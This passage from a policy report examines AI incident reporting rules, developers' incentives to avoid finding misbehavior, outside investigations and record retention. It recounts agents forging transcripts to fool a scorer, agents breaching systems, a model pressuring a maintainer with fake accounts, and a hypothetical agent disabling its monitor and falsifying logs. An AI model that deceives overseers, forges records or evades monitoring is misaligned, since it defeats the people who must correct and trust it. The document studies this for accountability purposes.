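SB 53 sets no such minimum. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on the law's implementation from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise. The law therefore relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The EU's AI Act requires more. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, evaluate their models with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, and conduct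 and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers therefore have a duty to look for misbehavior, although the article itself doesn't specify how much testing they must do.

A minimum for model misbehavior could specify:

- which models the developer must examine, including unreleased ones that its own staff use, and how often;
- what share of agent runs a person or a program must review, and how soon after the run;
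- which kinds of conduct the review must look for, such as switching off monitoring, altering logs or reaching outside systems;
- how the developer shows that the review works, for instance by planting known examples of misbehavior among the transcripts and counting how many the reviewers catch.

The share of runs a developer reviews matters a great deal when misbehavior is rare. Anthropic's July review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. If each incident had occupied one run, a random sample of 10% would have had a 27% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of half would have had an 88% chance. As a rule of thumb, to be 95% sure of including at least one case of a behavior, a developer has to review about three divided by the behavior's frequency. If the behavior happens once in 50,000 runs, the developer has to review 150,000 runs, or 187,500 if reviewers overlook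 a fifth of the cases.

A duty to search is also easier to enforce than a duty to report, because the regulator only has to prove that the search didn't happen, not that there was anything to find. In the worked example, the developer that always obeys the reporting duty loses $0.5m by searching. A $1m fine for skipping the search would be enough to change its decision if the chance of getting caught were above 50%, which an agency could probably achieve by asking for the review records. A fine of the same size was far too small to stop a developer from concealing a finding, and that problem remains because a developer can run the required search and keep quiet about the result.

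Many engineers will object that fixed tests become a formality. Staff do only what is on the list, and the list soon goes out of date. Worse, a system may behave differently while it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized the official laboratory emissions test and fully switched on the pollution controls only during that test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University came across the discrepancy when they measured the cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment.

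AI models can evade a test without anyone programming them to. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved a task. They did extensive research on altering the transcripts and worked out how to make it appear that they had run a different command. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained such forgeries, all of them small. If a law names transcript review as the required test, its drafters should expect some models to try to manipulate the transcripts.

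The objection does not seem fatal, because it applies mainly to fixed questions. A rule about how many real runs to review is harder to satisfy by rote, since reviewers must read whatever the model did that month. The planted examples would also reveal a review that had become a formality, if someone outside the review team chose them. Letting an agency revise the minimum without a new statute, as Arnold and Llerena recommend for the scope of incident reporting, would address the rest of the objection. A legislature could then set how much developers must search, which changes slowly, and let developers choose most of the methods.

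### Investigators whom the developer invites

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach is the most detailed outside look at model misbehavior so far. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of intrusion. When they noted that this set might be incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader one, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

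To check the new set of transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Their findings also differ from the first public accounts of the breach. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, and METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

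OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out earlier incidents during training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigation also didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation process or its planned fixes. The report therefore can't establish whether OpenAI should have understood the warnings of late May, which is the first thing a regulator would ask under a constructive knowledge standard. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. It withheld some details of how the main model was trained and used, and limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty.

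The investigators also had too much data to read themselves, so they left most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its analysis and couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

Investigators who need a developer to invite them back have a reason to be gentle, much as the developer has a reason not to look. METR acknowledges this pressure. It took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. Its investigators write that they knew a serious incident report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, and nothing in the report suggests that they shouldn't.

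OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that METR and Redwood's work informed its analysis. But METR didn't see the report before publication, and checking its claims was out of scope.

METR has also tried investigating without waiting for a scandal. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the report documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, and METR proposed that companies log misbehavior systematically and open the most serious cases to deeper investigation. Systematic logging would give outsiders a list of incidents to choose from, whereas OpenAI chose both the incident and the dates in the Hugging Face investigation.

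### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes periodic reports on the risks of its models. In its August 2026 report, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers another disclosure in that report, an eleven-month lapse in filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A company required to report regularly may well disclose things it would not have announced separately.

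Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the misalignment estimate on METR's behalf. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

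One extra document was thus enough to give outsiders a less favorable view of how well Anthropic was looking for misbehavior. They still couldn't see the logs or anything else Anthropic hadn't put in its report. If the company never ran a particular search, the report would show this only if somebody had written it down.

On October 15 Anthropic announced much wider access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's, to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company understands. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access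 to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). AI companies had also pledged in their September accord with the White House to work with external auditors or evaluators.

Two METR publications of November 5 show how that works. Both concern how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, rather than misbehavior. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive other non-public data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers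 move faster.

METR published the little it saw in October. It saw a great deal in November, but the public had to take much of that on trust. The November arrangement is better for checking whether a developer looks for misbehavior, because the evaluators can ask which searches the company turned down and may disclose that a redaction mattered to their conclusions. The arrangement still depends on Anthropic's consent.

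### Checks that need no invitation

The EU's AI Office can investigate a developer without its consent. Fischer and Presta report that the office judged OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach insufficient before opening its investigation. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If those are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. It must protect trade secrets, so the public may see little beyond the outcome. Arnold and Llerena point out that the act does let the Commission share confidential information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

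It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach, because the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but aren't binding. The testing duty in Article 55 could matter more here than the reporting duty, because the AI Office can ask whether OpenAI adequately evaluated a covered model without first deciding whether the breach was a serious incident. However, OpenAI might argue that the act doesn't cover an unreleased research prototype.

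*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that had no access to OpenAI and worked from published documents. In May, OpenAI published the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish and follow. In it, the company promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project counts at least three violations.

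OpenAI is confident that it complied. It assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older internal scheme, the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project replies that the older scheme has no assessment for loss of control. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assessed that danger without publishing the result or never assessed it.

The complaint was possible only because OpenAI had made a specific promise. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies choose the rules themselves and then have to follow them. If OpenAI had promised only to "consider" loss of control, the watchdog would have had much weaker grounds for a complaint. SB 53 thus gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, just as a discovery trigger gives them a reason to search less thoroughly. A statutory minimum would help with both problems.

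| Check | Access | What stays hidden | Could it reveal a search that nobody ran? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | transcripts, agents' messages, interviews | earlier warnings, OpenAI's own investigation, redacted details | no, because OpenAI's search process was out of scope |
| METR's October review of Anthropic | the internal risk report | logs, and anything the report omits | only as a gap in the evidence |
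| METR's wider access at Anthropic | internal tools and data | redacted evidence, from the public but not from METR | yes, if the evaluators ask |
| EU AI Office | documents on demand, and the model if necessary | confidential material, from the public | yes, if the office asks |
| Midas Project | published documents | everything unpublished | only if the developer had promised to publish the result |

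### Making outside checks compulsory

GovAI wants the law to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants someone to check whether developers fix the failures. GovAI says the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. It notes that even the EU's rules don't require an independent external investigation. If the law also let the investigator set the scope, OpenAI's handling of the late-May warnings could not have been left out.

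A compulsory investigation can start only after somebody notices an incident. Including near misses helps because there are more of them, but it also gives developers another reason to avoid finding them. The proposal therefore works best if developers are also required to do a minimum search for incidents and near misses. Investigators could then compare what the developer reported with what the required search should have found, if the logs still exist.

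The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further and place government evaluators inside AI companies, as Hashim and colleagues describe. Because the evaluators would work there every day, they could learn that a manager had turned down a log scan and ask why, without waiting for an incident. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give companies more reason to search for misbehavior to protect themselves.

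How much such evaluators would achieve depends on details Congress would have to settle, such as whether they could read raw transcripts and whether anyone would publish their findings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. It publishes their inspection reports and limits how long each inspector stays at one site, so that inspectors don't grow too close to the staff. AI evaluators would face a similar risk, and fewer people have the skills to replace them. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start until 18 months after Congress passed it.

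## Making sure that findings are written down and kept

An evaluator working inside an AI company, or an inspector arriving after an incident, can examine only what employees and their software recorded and kept. Companies have legal reasons to limit what they record and keep.

### What a written finding can cost

Suppose an engineer writes in a ticket on March 3, "agent switched off its monitor and hid it". If the incident is reportable in California, the ticket is good evidence that the company discovered it that day, which would make the report due by March 18. Without the ticket, the company could argue that it discovered the incident weeks later, when its lawyers finished their review.

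The ticket can also turn up in a lawsuit. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. If the same agent damages a customer's files in June, the customer's lawyer will ask for everything the company wrote about the agent, and can use the ticket to argue that the company had known of the danger for three months. A manager who replied to the ticket would have trouble denying that they knew too.

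McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that this creates a "perverse incentive structure", in which the companies best able to understand AI failures are the most reluctant to document them. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI. He wanted companies to collect and share such records too, but after eight years that has not happened in the way he hoped. He points to a March 2026 verdict that held Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about two thousand other suits were pending. His note draws on long experience and many conversations, but it gives no example of a finding that an AI developer declined to write down.

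People disagree about whether reporting incidents raises a company's legal risk. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes Thierer, a commentator who thinks it could invite lawsuits, and Jeanmarie of the Future Society, who thinks a well-designed system lowers the risk because companies must show in court that they acted reasonably. Both could be right, since a record that a company found a danger helps its defense if the company fixed the danger and hurts it if the company left it alone.

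Companies can keep some documents out of a lawsuit by involving lawyers. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications for the purpose of legal advice, including those with a consultant whom the lawyer hires to help. A related rule, work-product protection, covers documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. Neither rule covers the underlying facts. If an agent deleted a log, a court can order the company to hand over the server records and make an engineer testify about what she saw. But the company may be able to withhold a memo in which an expert explains to the lawyer why the agent deleted the log.

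### General Motors and the ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small General Motors cars could slip out of the "run" position while driving, which stalled the engine and could keep the airbags from deploying in a crash. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes a Cobalt that stalled on a GM test track as early as 2004, when the driver's knee grazed the key fob. GM began its recall in February 2014, and by the end of March it covered about 2.2 million vehicles in the United States. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) reports 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

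GM's reporting duty was triggered by discovery. A carmaker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety must notify NHTSA within five working days.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) reproduces twelve slides on how to write documents, from a training session GM held for engineers in January 2008. One slide lists "judgment words" to avoid. The list includes "defect", "safety", "serious", "dangerous" and "problem", along with lurid terms that any company might ask its engineers to avoid, such as "deathtrap" and "rolling sarcophagus". The next slide gives substitutes, such as "issue, condition, matter" for a problem and "does not perform to design" for a defective part. An engineer who followed this advice could describe a fault in full without writing the sentence that would start the five-day reporting period.

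Part of the advice was sound. In the slides, GM told engineers to follow up every product risk until somebody had dealt with it. It also preferred a comment that the wipers ran for three or four seconds and then quit to one that read "scary for the customer", and the first is more useful to anybody who has to repair the wipers. Another slide is harder to defend. It quotes a 1999 DaimlerChrysler memo that lawyers had used against that company at trial. The memo listed the pros and cons of a survey that NHTSA wanted. One "significant risk" was that the survey could lend "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored". The memo is a rare written record of a company weighing whether to investigate, and GM showed it to engineers as a warning about what to write.

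It is uncertain whether the slides delayed the recall. The session dealt with interior trim, not ignition switches, and NHTSA's acting head said only that such training "could have compounded" GM's other problems (Friedman, 2014, *GM Consent Order Press Conference*).

The missing notes probably did more damage. GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed more than 41 million documents (Los Angeles Times, *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*). In *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, Valukas (2014) traced the switch through one committee after another but could not identify who had made the decisions. A number of employees told his team that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any (quoted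 in Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*). The investigators found no order banning notes, so this belief was apparently enough to stop employees from taking them.

Other records existed but were misleading. CNN's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that GM's draft of a 2005 service bulletin said the cars could "stall", but that GM left this warning out of the version it sent to dealers and NHTSA. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number. As a result, according to a document from the Senate Commerce Committee, investigators couldn't understand for years why cars with apparently identical switches performed differently.

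NHTSA built its case on what GM's staff and suppliers had written down anyway. Friedman cited a 2009 supplier report and a September 2012 email in which a GM engineer explained that a driver's knee could turn off the ignition, which would keep the airbags from deploying. The email let the agency show that GM knew this by 2012, more than a year before the recall.

People still disagree about what caused the delay. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, stressed that Valukas had found "no conspiracy" to cover up facts (Fortune's *GM fires 15 workers following internal recall probe* (2014)). The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) called his report an "elaborate whitewash". Minutes of the meetings would have helped settle the disagreement.

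Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, GM admitted that it had failed to report in time and paid $35 million, the maximum for a related series of violations. It had to retrain employees and expressly disavow the kind of advice in the slides. It also had to stop postponing recall meetings until it had found the exact cause of a defect. Those two commitments have no end date. For a year, GM also had to send NHTSA a monthly list of every safety issue its investigators were considering. The order does not require GM to keep minutes of its safety meetings, although it did require the company to discuss Valukas's recommendations with the agency.

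### Breach reports that nobody wrote

GM is a single, unusually bad case, and cybersecurity offers better evidence of a general practice. When hackers break into a company's systems, the company often calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires a forensic firm to investigate. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged the forensic firm to write a final report, and about half routinely told it not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

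Many of the lawyers blamed recent court rulings. After a 2019 breach exposed the data of about 100 million Capital One customers, the bank's law firm directed an investigation by Mandiant, a forensic company. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report to the customers who were suing it, because the bank hadn't shown that the report would have been any different without the threat of a lawsuit. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant before the breach, and it had shared the report with its board and dozens of technical employees. A Pennsylvania court ruled similarly in 2021 against Rutter's, whose forensic firm had worked alongside the company's own technical staff. One lawyer had obtained written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling, and afterwards went without them in at least 75%.

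A company that wants privilege therefore has reason to hire investigators who don't know its systems, show their conclusions to as few employees as possible, and leave recommendations out of the report, all of which make it harder for the company to learn. One lawyer explained that if a report recommends nine improvements and the client makes three, failing to make the other six will look like negligence after the next breach. Investigators complained that without written recommendations, technical staff had nothing to show senior managers when they asked for money to fix the weaknesses.

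The reports that do exist give too favorable a picture. Several lawyers were more likely to ask for a report when hackers had got through good defenses than when the client's security had been very poor. A regulator who read only those reports would therefore learn the least about the companies with the poorest security.

Schwarcz and colleagues caution that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or exactly what causes it. They also suspect that some lawyers exaggerate the danger, because most breaches never lead to a lawsuit and the emphasis on privilege keeps lawyers in charge of the response. *Lessons Lost*, a companion paper by Woods, Böhme and colleagues, added data on commercial relationships and an online workshop to validate the results.

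Their findings on security tests before a breach are especially relevant to AI. Privilege rarely covers such tests, so a company that feared its own records would have good reason to skip them. Most interviewees considered this danger more theoretical than real, because the benefit of preventing a breach far outweighed the legal risk. But lawyers did tone down test reports, and one told a forensic team to leave an alarming report in draft form. Fear of lawsuits thus seems to have affected what companies wrote much more than whether they tested. This is some of the best evidence against the view that developers will stop testing, but the researchers could have missed companies that decided not to test, because they interviewed outside lawyers and hired firms, which such companies would not have used.

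### The records of an AI investigation

An AI developer's software produces many records without anyone deciding to write them, which is an advantage over a meeting of car engineers.

| Record | What investigators can't reconstruct without it |
|---|---|
| Transcripts of a model's reasoning and output | what the model appeared to be trying to do, and whether it hid anything |
| Agent logs of commands, files and connections | what the model did to which systems, and whether its transcript is accurate |
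| Monitor alerts and the notes that close them | when the company first had a warning, and why staff dismissed it |
| Employees' chat messages | who knew, and whether anyone turned down a search |
| Evaluation write-ups | how the company interpreted the behavior, and whether it thought the risk had risen |

The first two matter most for understanding the model, and the other three for deciding whether the developer broke a reporting duty. METR's investigators could trace messages on the OpenAI agents' board to individual agents only because they had the transcripts. Some of those agents had forged parts of their transcripts, so at least one copy of the logs should be kept where no agent can change it.

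Companies commonly delete system logs and chat messages on a schedule. For years, Google's internal chat system deleted many one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee changed the default setting. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve chats it needed to keep for an antitrust case. AI developers publish little about how long they keep records of internal runs.

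Investigators also need to know exactly which model they are investigating. Updating a model without changing its name can cause the same confusion as GM's unchanged part number. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, a discussion forum post, proposes that a response team spend the first six hours securing logs and recording model and evaluation versions, before anyone settles on an explanation.

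Developers will largely keep transcripts and agent logs anyway, because nobody can fix a model without examples of what it did wrong. They have less reason to keep documents that record dates or judgments. To retrain a model, a team needs a few hundred transcripts in which it misbehaved, but not a memo that records when the head of research heard about them or whether the behavior makes a catastrophe more likely. Even documents that would help with repairs may not get written. Hacked companies needed written recommendations for their repairs, but many of their lawyers told the forensic firms not to write any.

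McGregor's advice to companies shows how this separation could work. He recommends that in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase liability. The March 3 ticket might become a rule that agents may not edit monitoring settings. This is better than losing the lesson, and may well make the model safer. But the rule omits the date, the model version and what happened, so a regulator could learn almost nothing from it.

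### Rules for keeping records, and their limits

**Retention periods.** GovAI recommends that the law specify which data frontier developers must preserve. The cases of 2026 suggest a minimum period. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, the record of the Medicare breach of June 19 would have disappeared on July 19, the day of the alert that prompted its investigation. A 90-day limit would have erased the record of the first visa application before Anthropic found it, and a six-month limit would have erased the record of Anthropic's January intrusion. One year would have covered every case in the earlier table, but it is probably still too short, because developers can find old incidents only where the records have survived.

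Storing transcripts is affordable. If a transcript takes up one megabyte and storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, Anthropic's 141,006 test runs would cost about $3 a month to store, and five billion runs would cost about $100,000 a month. The larger expense comes when a lawsuit begins and lawyers have to search everything the company kept.

Privacy is a stronger objection. Customers tell chatbots about their illnesses and their marriages, and many expect the company to delete what they wrote. In May 2025, a court hearing a copyright suit by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI objected, citing its users' privacy. A reporting law can avoid most of this conflict by requiring full retention only for training, evaluation and the developer's internal use, where outsiders see least. It could require developers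 to keep customers' conversations only if a monitor has flagged them.

**Required fields.** The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign, sets out what a serious incident report must contain. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), this includes a timeline, the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions and the root cause. Signatories must keep the related documents for at least five years. These terms help only after somebody has recognized a serious incident. An internal record could start earlier, with the monitor's alert, and state:

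- when the alert arrived, and who first read it;
- the model version, its instructions and its permissions;
- where the company stores the raw logs;
- what happened, in plain words;
- who decided whether the incident was reportable, when, and why.

If software opens the record automatically, nobody has to choose to create evidence. Legally requiring the record would also make it harder to claim privilege over it. The health insurer Premera tried to withhold security audits from before a breach, but the court treated them as normal business even though a lawyer had supervised them. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that technical work doesn't become privileged just because the law requires it and a lawyer coordinates it. But a developer can still fill in every field with the kind of bland phrases GM taught its employees, and an incident that sets off no alert gets no record.

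**Sanctions for destroying evidence.** Federal courts can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to a company if it deleted them to keep them from the other side. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime under the same statute that prosecutors used against Cruise. But a company's duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit normally begins only when it can foresee the lawsuit. The researcher and supervisor in the earlier example, who let a transcript disappear on the ordinary schedule, might therefore have broken no preservation rule. If the law set a fixed retention period, deleting the transcript before the period ended would be a violation. A statute could also let the state presume, when a required log is missing, that the developer discovered the incident on the log's date, unless the developer shows that it lost the log by accident.

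Better records, like tougher enforcement, make it more likely that a developer's unreported findings will be exposed. This can push the developer to report what it already knows, but it can also lead it to stop looking for misbehavior, unless the law requires it to look or reduces what it loses by reporting.

**Protection for repairs.** Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent or its product was defective. The rule exists so that companies won't leave a hazard in place because fixing it might look like admitting fault. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest a similar rule for the response to a breach. Such a rule would suit a developer that retrains a model after an incident, but its protection would be incomplete. Rule 407 limits only what a jury may hear, so the other side can still demand evidence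 of the repair in discovery. It also doesn't protect a list of repairs that the company considered but never made.

For that reason they prefer a new privilege that would cover the whole response to a breach, whether or not lawyers take part, and that a company would keep even if it shared the documents with insurers or regulators. In exchange, companies would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. The privilege would start with the breach and exclude earlier tests, because the interviews gave little sign that fear of lawsuits was discouraging those tests. Testing and incident response are harder to separate for AI misbehavior. A routine test that reveals a model has deceived its monitoring is both a precaution and the discovery of an incident, so a drafter would have to decide which of the test's records the privilege covers.

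## Writing definitions that renaming cannot escape

A developer can keep complete logs and internal records of an event and still not report it to the state, because someone at the company has concluded that it doesn't fit the definition. For misbehavior that has hurt nobody, that conclusion depends on the deception category of the state laws, which covers an event only if it meets all five conditions.

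The more conditions a definition requires, the less likely even an honest reviewer is to report an event. Suppose a definition has five conditions, and a company lawyer thinks each is 80% likely to hold and treats them as independent. The chance that all five hold is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. She can conclude in good faith that the event probably isn't reportable, even though she thinks each condition is probably met.

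### The five conditions

In a hypothetical case, a coding agent on a developer's internal servers stops the program that records its commands, copies a file it has no permission to read, restarts the program, and writes a false log entry to cover the gap.

For the incident to be reportable under SB 53, the agent must have used "deceptive techniques", a phrase the law doesn't define. The obvious way to avoid reporting is to call the log entry an error. Language models often produce false statements with no sign of a plan, so "the agent hallucinated a log entry" is a believable description. The reasoning the model wrote just before the entry might contradict that description, and so might an experiment. Engineers could run the task 100 times with instructions that mention a log check and 100 times without. If false entries turned up 30 times in the first set and once in the second, random error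 would be a poor explanation for the difference.

The deception also has to be "against the frontier developer". A reviewer could write that the entry misled only an automated script, or only the contractor running the test. The best rebuttal is evidence of who uses the log. If the developer's staff or software rely on it to supervise the agent, a false entry deceives the developer, whoever else it misleads. Some serious deception falls outside this condition without any rewording. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the behavior severe, but the fake accounts were aimed at somebody who had nothing to do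 with Anthropic or the test.

The definition also requires a purpose, because the model must deceive "to subvert the controls or monitoring". The reviewer can avoid it by writing that the agent stopped the recording program because it slowed the task down, or that the program was a debugging tool and never a control. If the agent stopped the recording just before a forbidden copy and restarted it straight afterwards, it doesn't appear to have been saving time. The company's own documents may also list the program as a safeguard, which would contradict the claim that it was never a control.

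Deception is exempt if it happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exemption makes sense because testers who set out to provoke deception may succeed hundreds of times in a week, and the state doesn't need a report on each. But a company could stretch the evaluation afterwards, for example by describing all internal use of a new model as one long evaluation of its conduct. A written test plan can settle whether the exemption applies if it predates the run and names the behavior. If the plan covers hacking skill and the model forges a log, the exemption shouldn't apply.

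The event must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and this condition is the easiest to argue away because the law gives no baseline. If the developer put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 before the event and 1 in 5,000 after it, the risk would have doubled, which sounds material, but it would still be tiny. The reviewer can also write that staff already knew the model did such things, so the event did not increase the risk, and this argument gets stronger each time the model misbehaves.

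The company's own response to an event is probably the best rebuttal. A developer that cut off access to a model because of an event will struggle to argue that the event changed nothing. But if precautions can be used as evidence, companies may hesitate to take them, which is the problem that Rule 407 addresses for repairs.

Each of these descriptions could be honest. SB 53 bans misleading statements but excuses reasonable ones made in good faith, so the ban would apply to few of them.

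### The Hugging Face breach

Arnold and Llerena compared the breach with the definition in July, when little about the breach was public. They grouped the definition's conditions into three elements. The table lists each condition separately and adds the evidence that METR and Redwood published on August 26.

| Condition | Arnold and Llerena in July | Evidence from METR in August |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques | possible, but the models may simply have used every available means, and it wasn't public whether they had hidden anything | at least 96 transcripts contain forged results of commands |
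| Against the developer | possible, since the models tried to pass their developer's test with stolen information | the forgeries were meant for an automated scorer, and agents very rarely reasoned about evading people |
| To subvert controls or monitoring | possible, since the models bypassed restrictions | agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, including OpenAI's |
| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior | arguably met, because the test was meant to elicit hacking skill in a closed environment | the instructions allowed only one specific way of solving each task |
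| Materially increased catastrophic risk | the hardest to satisfy, with limited financial harm and no injuries | whether the agents would have done worse harm was out of scope |

The evidence of deception is much stronger than it was in July, but it fits the wording badly. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents were preparing to fool a check that didn't exist. But the forged results ended up in transcripts that OpenAI keeps as its record of what the agents did. Whether this was deception "against the frontier developer" depends on whether the phrase refers to the target the model meant to deceive or to the people who rely on the record. A drafter should choose the second meaning, which is easier to prove.

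Readers of the law also disagree about its exemption for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading is closer to the text, which exempts only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. KQED also omits the deception category from the duty, describing it as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. A developer's lawyer could still argue for the wider exemption.

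The condition on risk is the hardest to judge. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the potential consequences of its actions, and that this breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. But the statutory definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and the breach was such an attack on a far smaller scale, with hundreds of agents taking part. A careful reviewer could decide either way. It would help to know whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question.

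California officials decided that the breach wasn't reportable. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but a cybersecurity incident can also involve a model that deceives its developer, so the statement doesn't settle whether this breach was reportable.

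Snow spoke sixteen days before METR published its evidence of forged transcripts. The office may have had private information from OpenAI, and the conclusion may be right anyway because of the condition on risk. Still, an early decision that nothing is reportable is hard to correct. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) summarizes a bill under which a developer that learns more after its initial report may file an amended one, but a developer that never filed has no report to amend. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs that committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

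In November the state sued OpenAI over the breach, under its unfair competition and nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about every incident it knew of. Even if the allegations are accurate, SB 53's loss-of-control category requires a death or an injury. OpenAI could have labeled all of these incidents "loss of control" without owing the state a report under that category, so a definition this narrow gives a developer little reason to relabel incidents.

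### Honest disagreement about the failures of 2026

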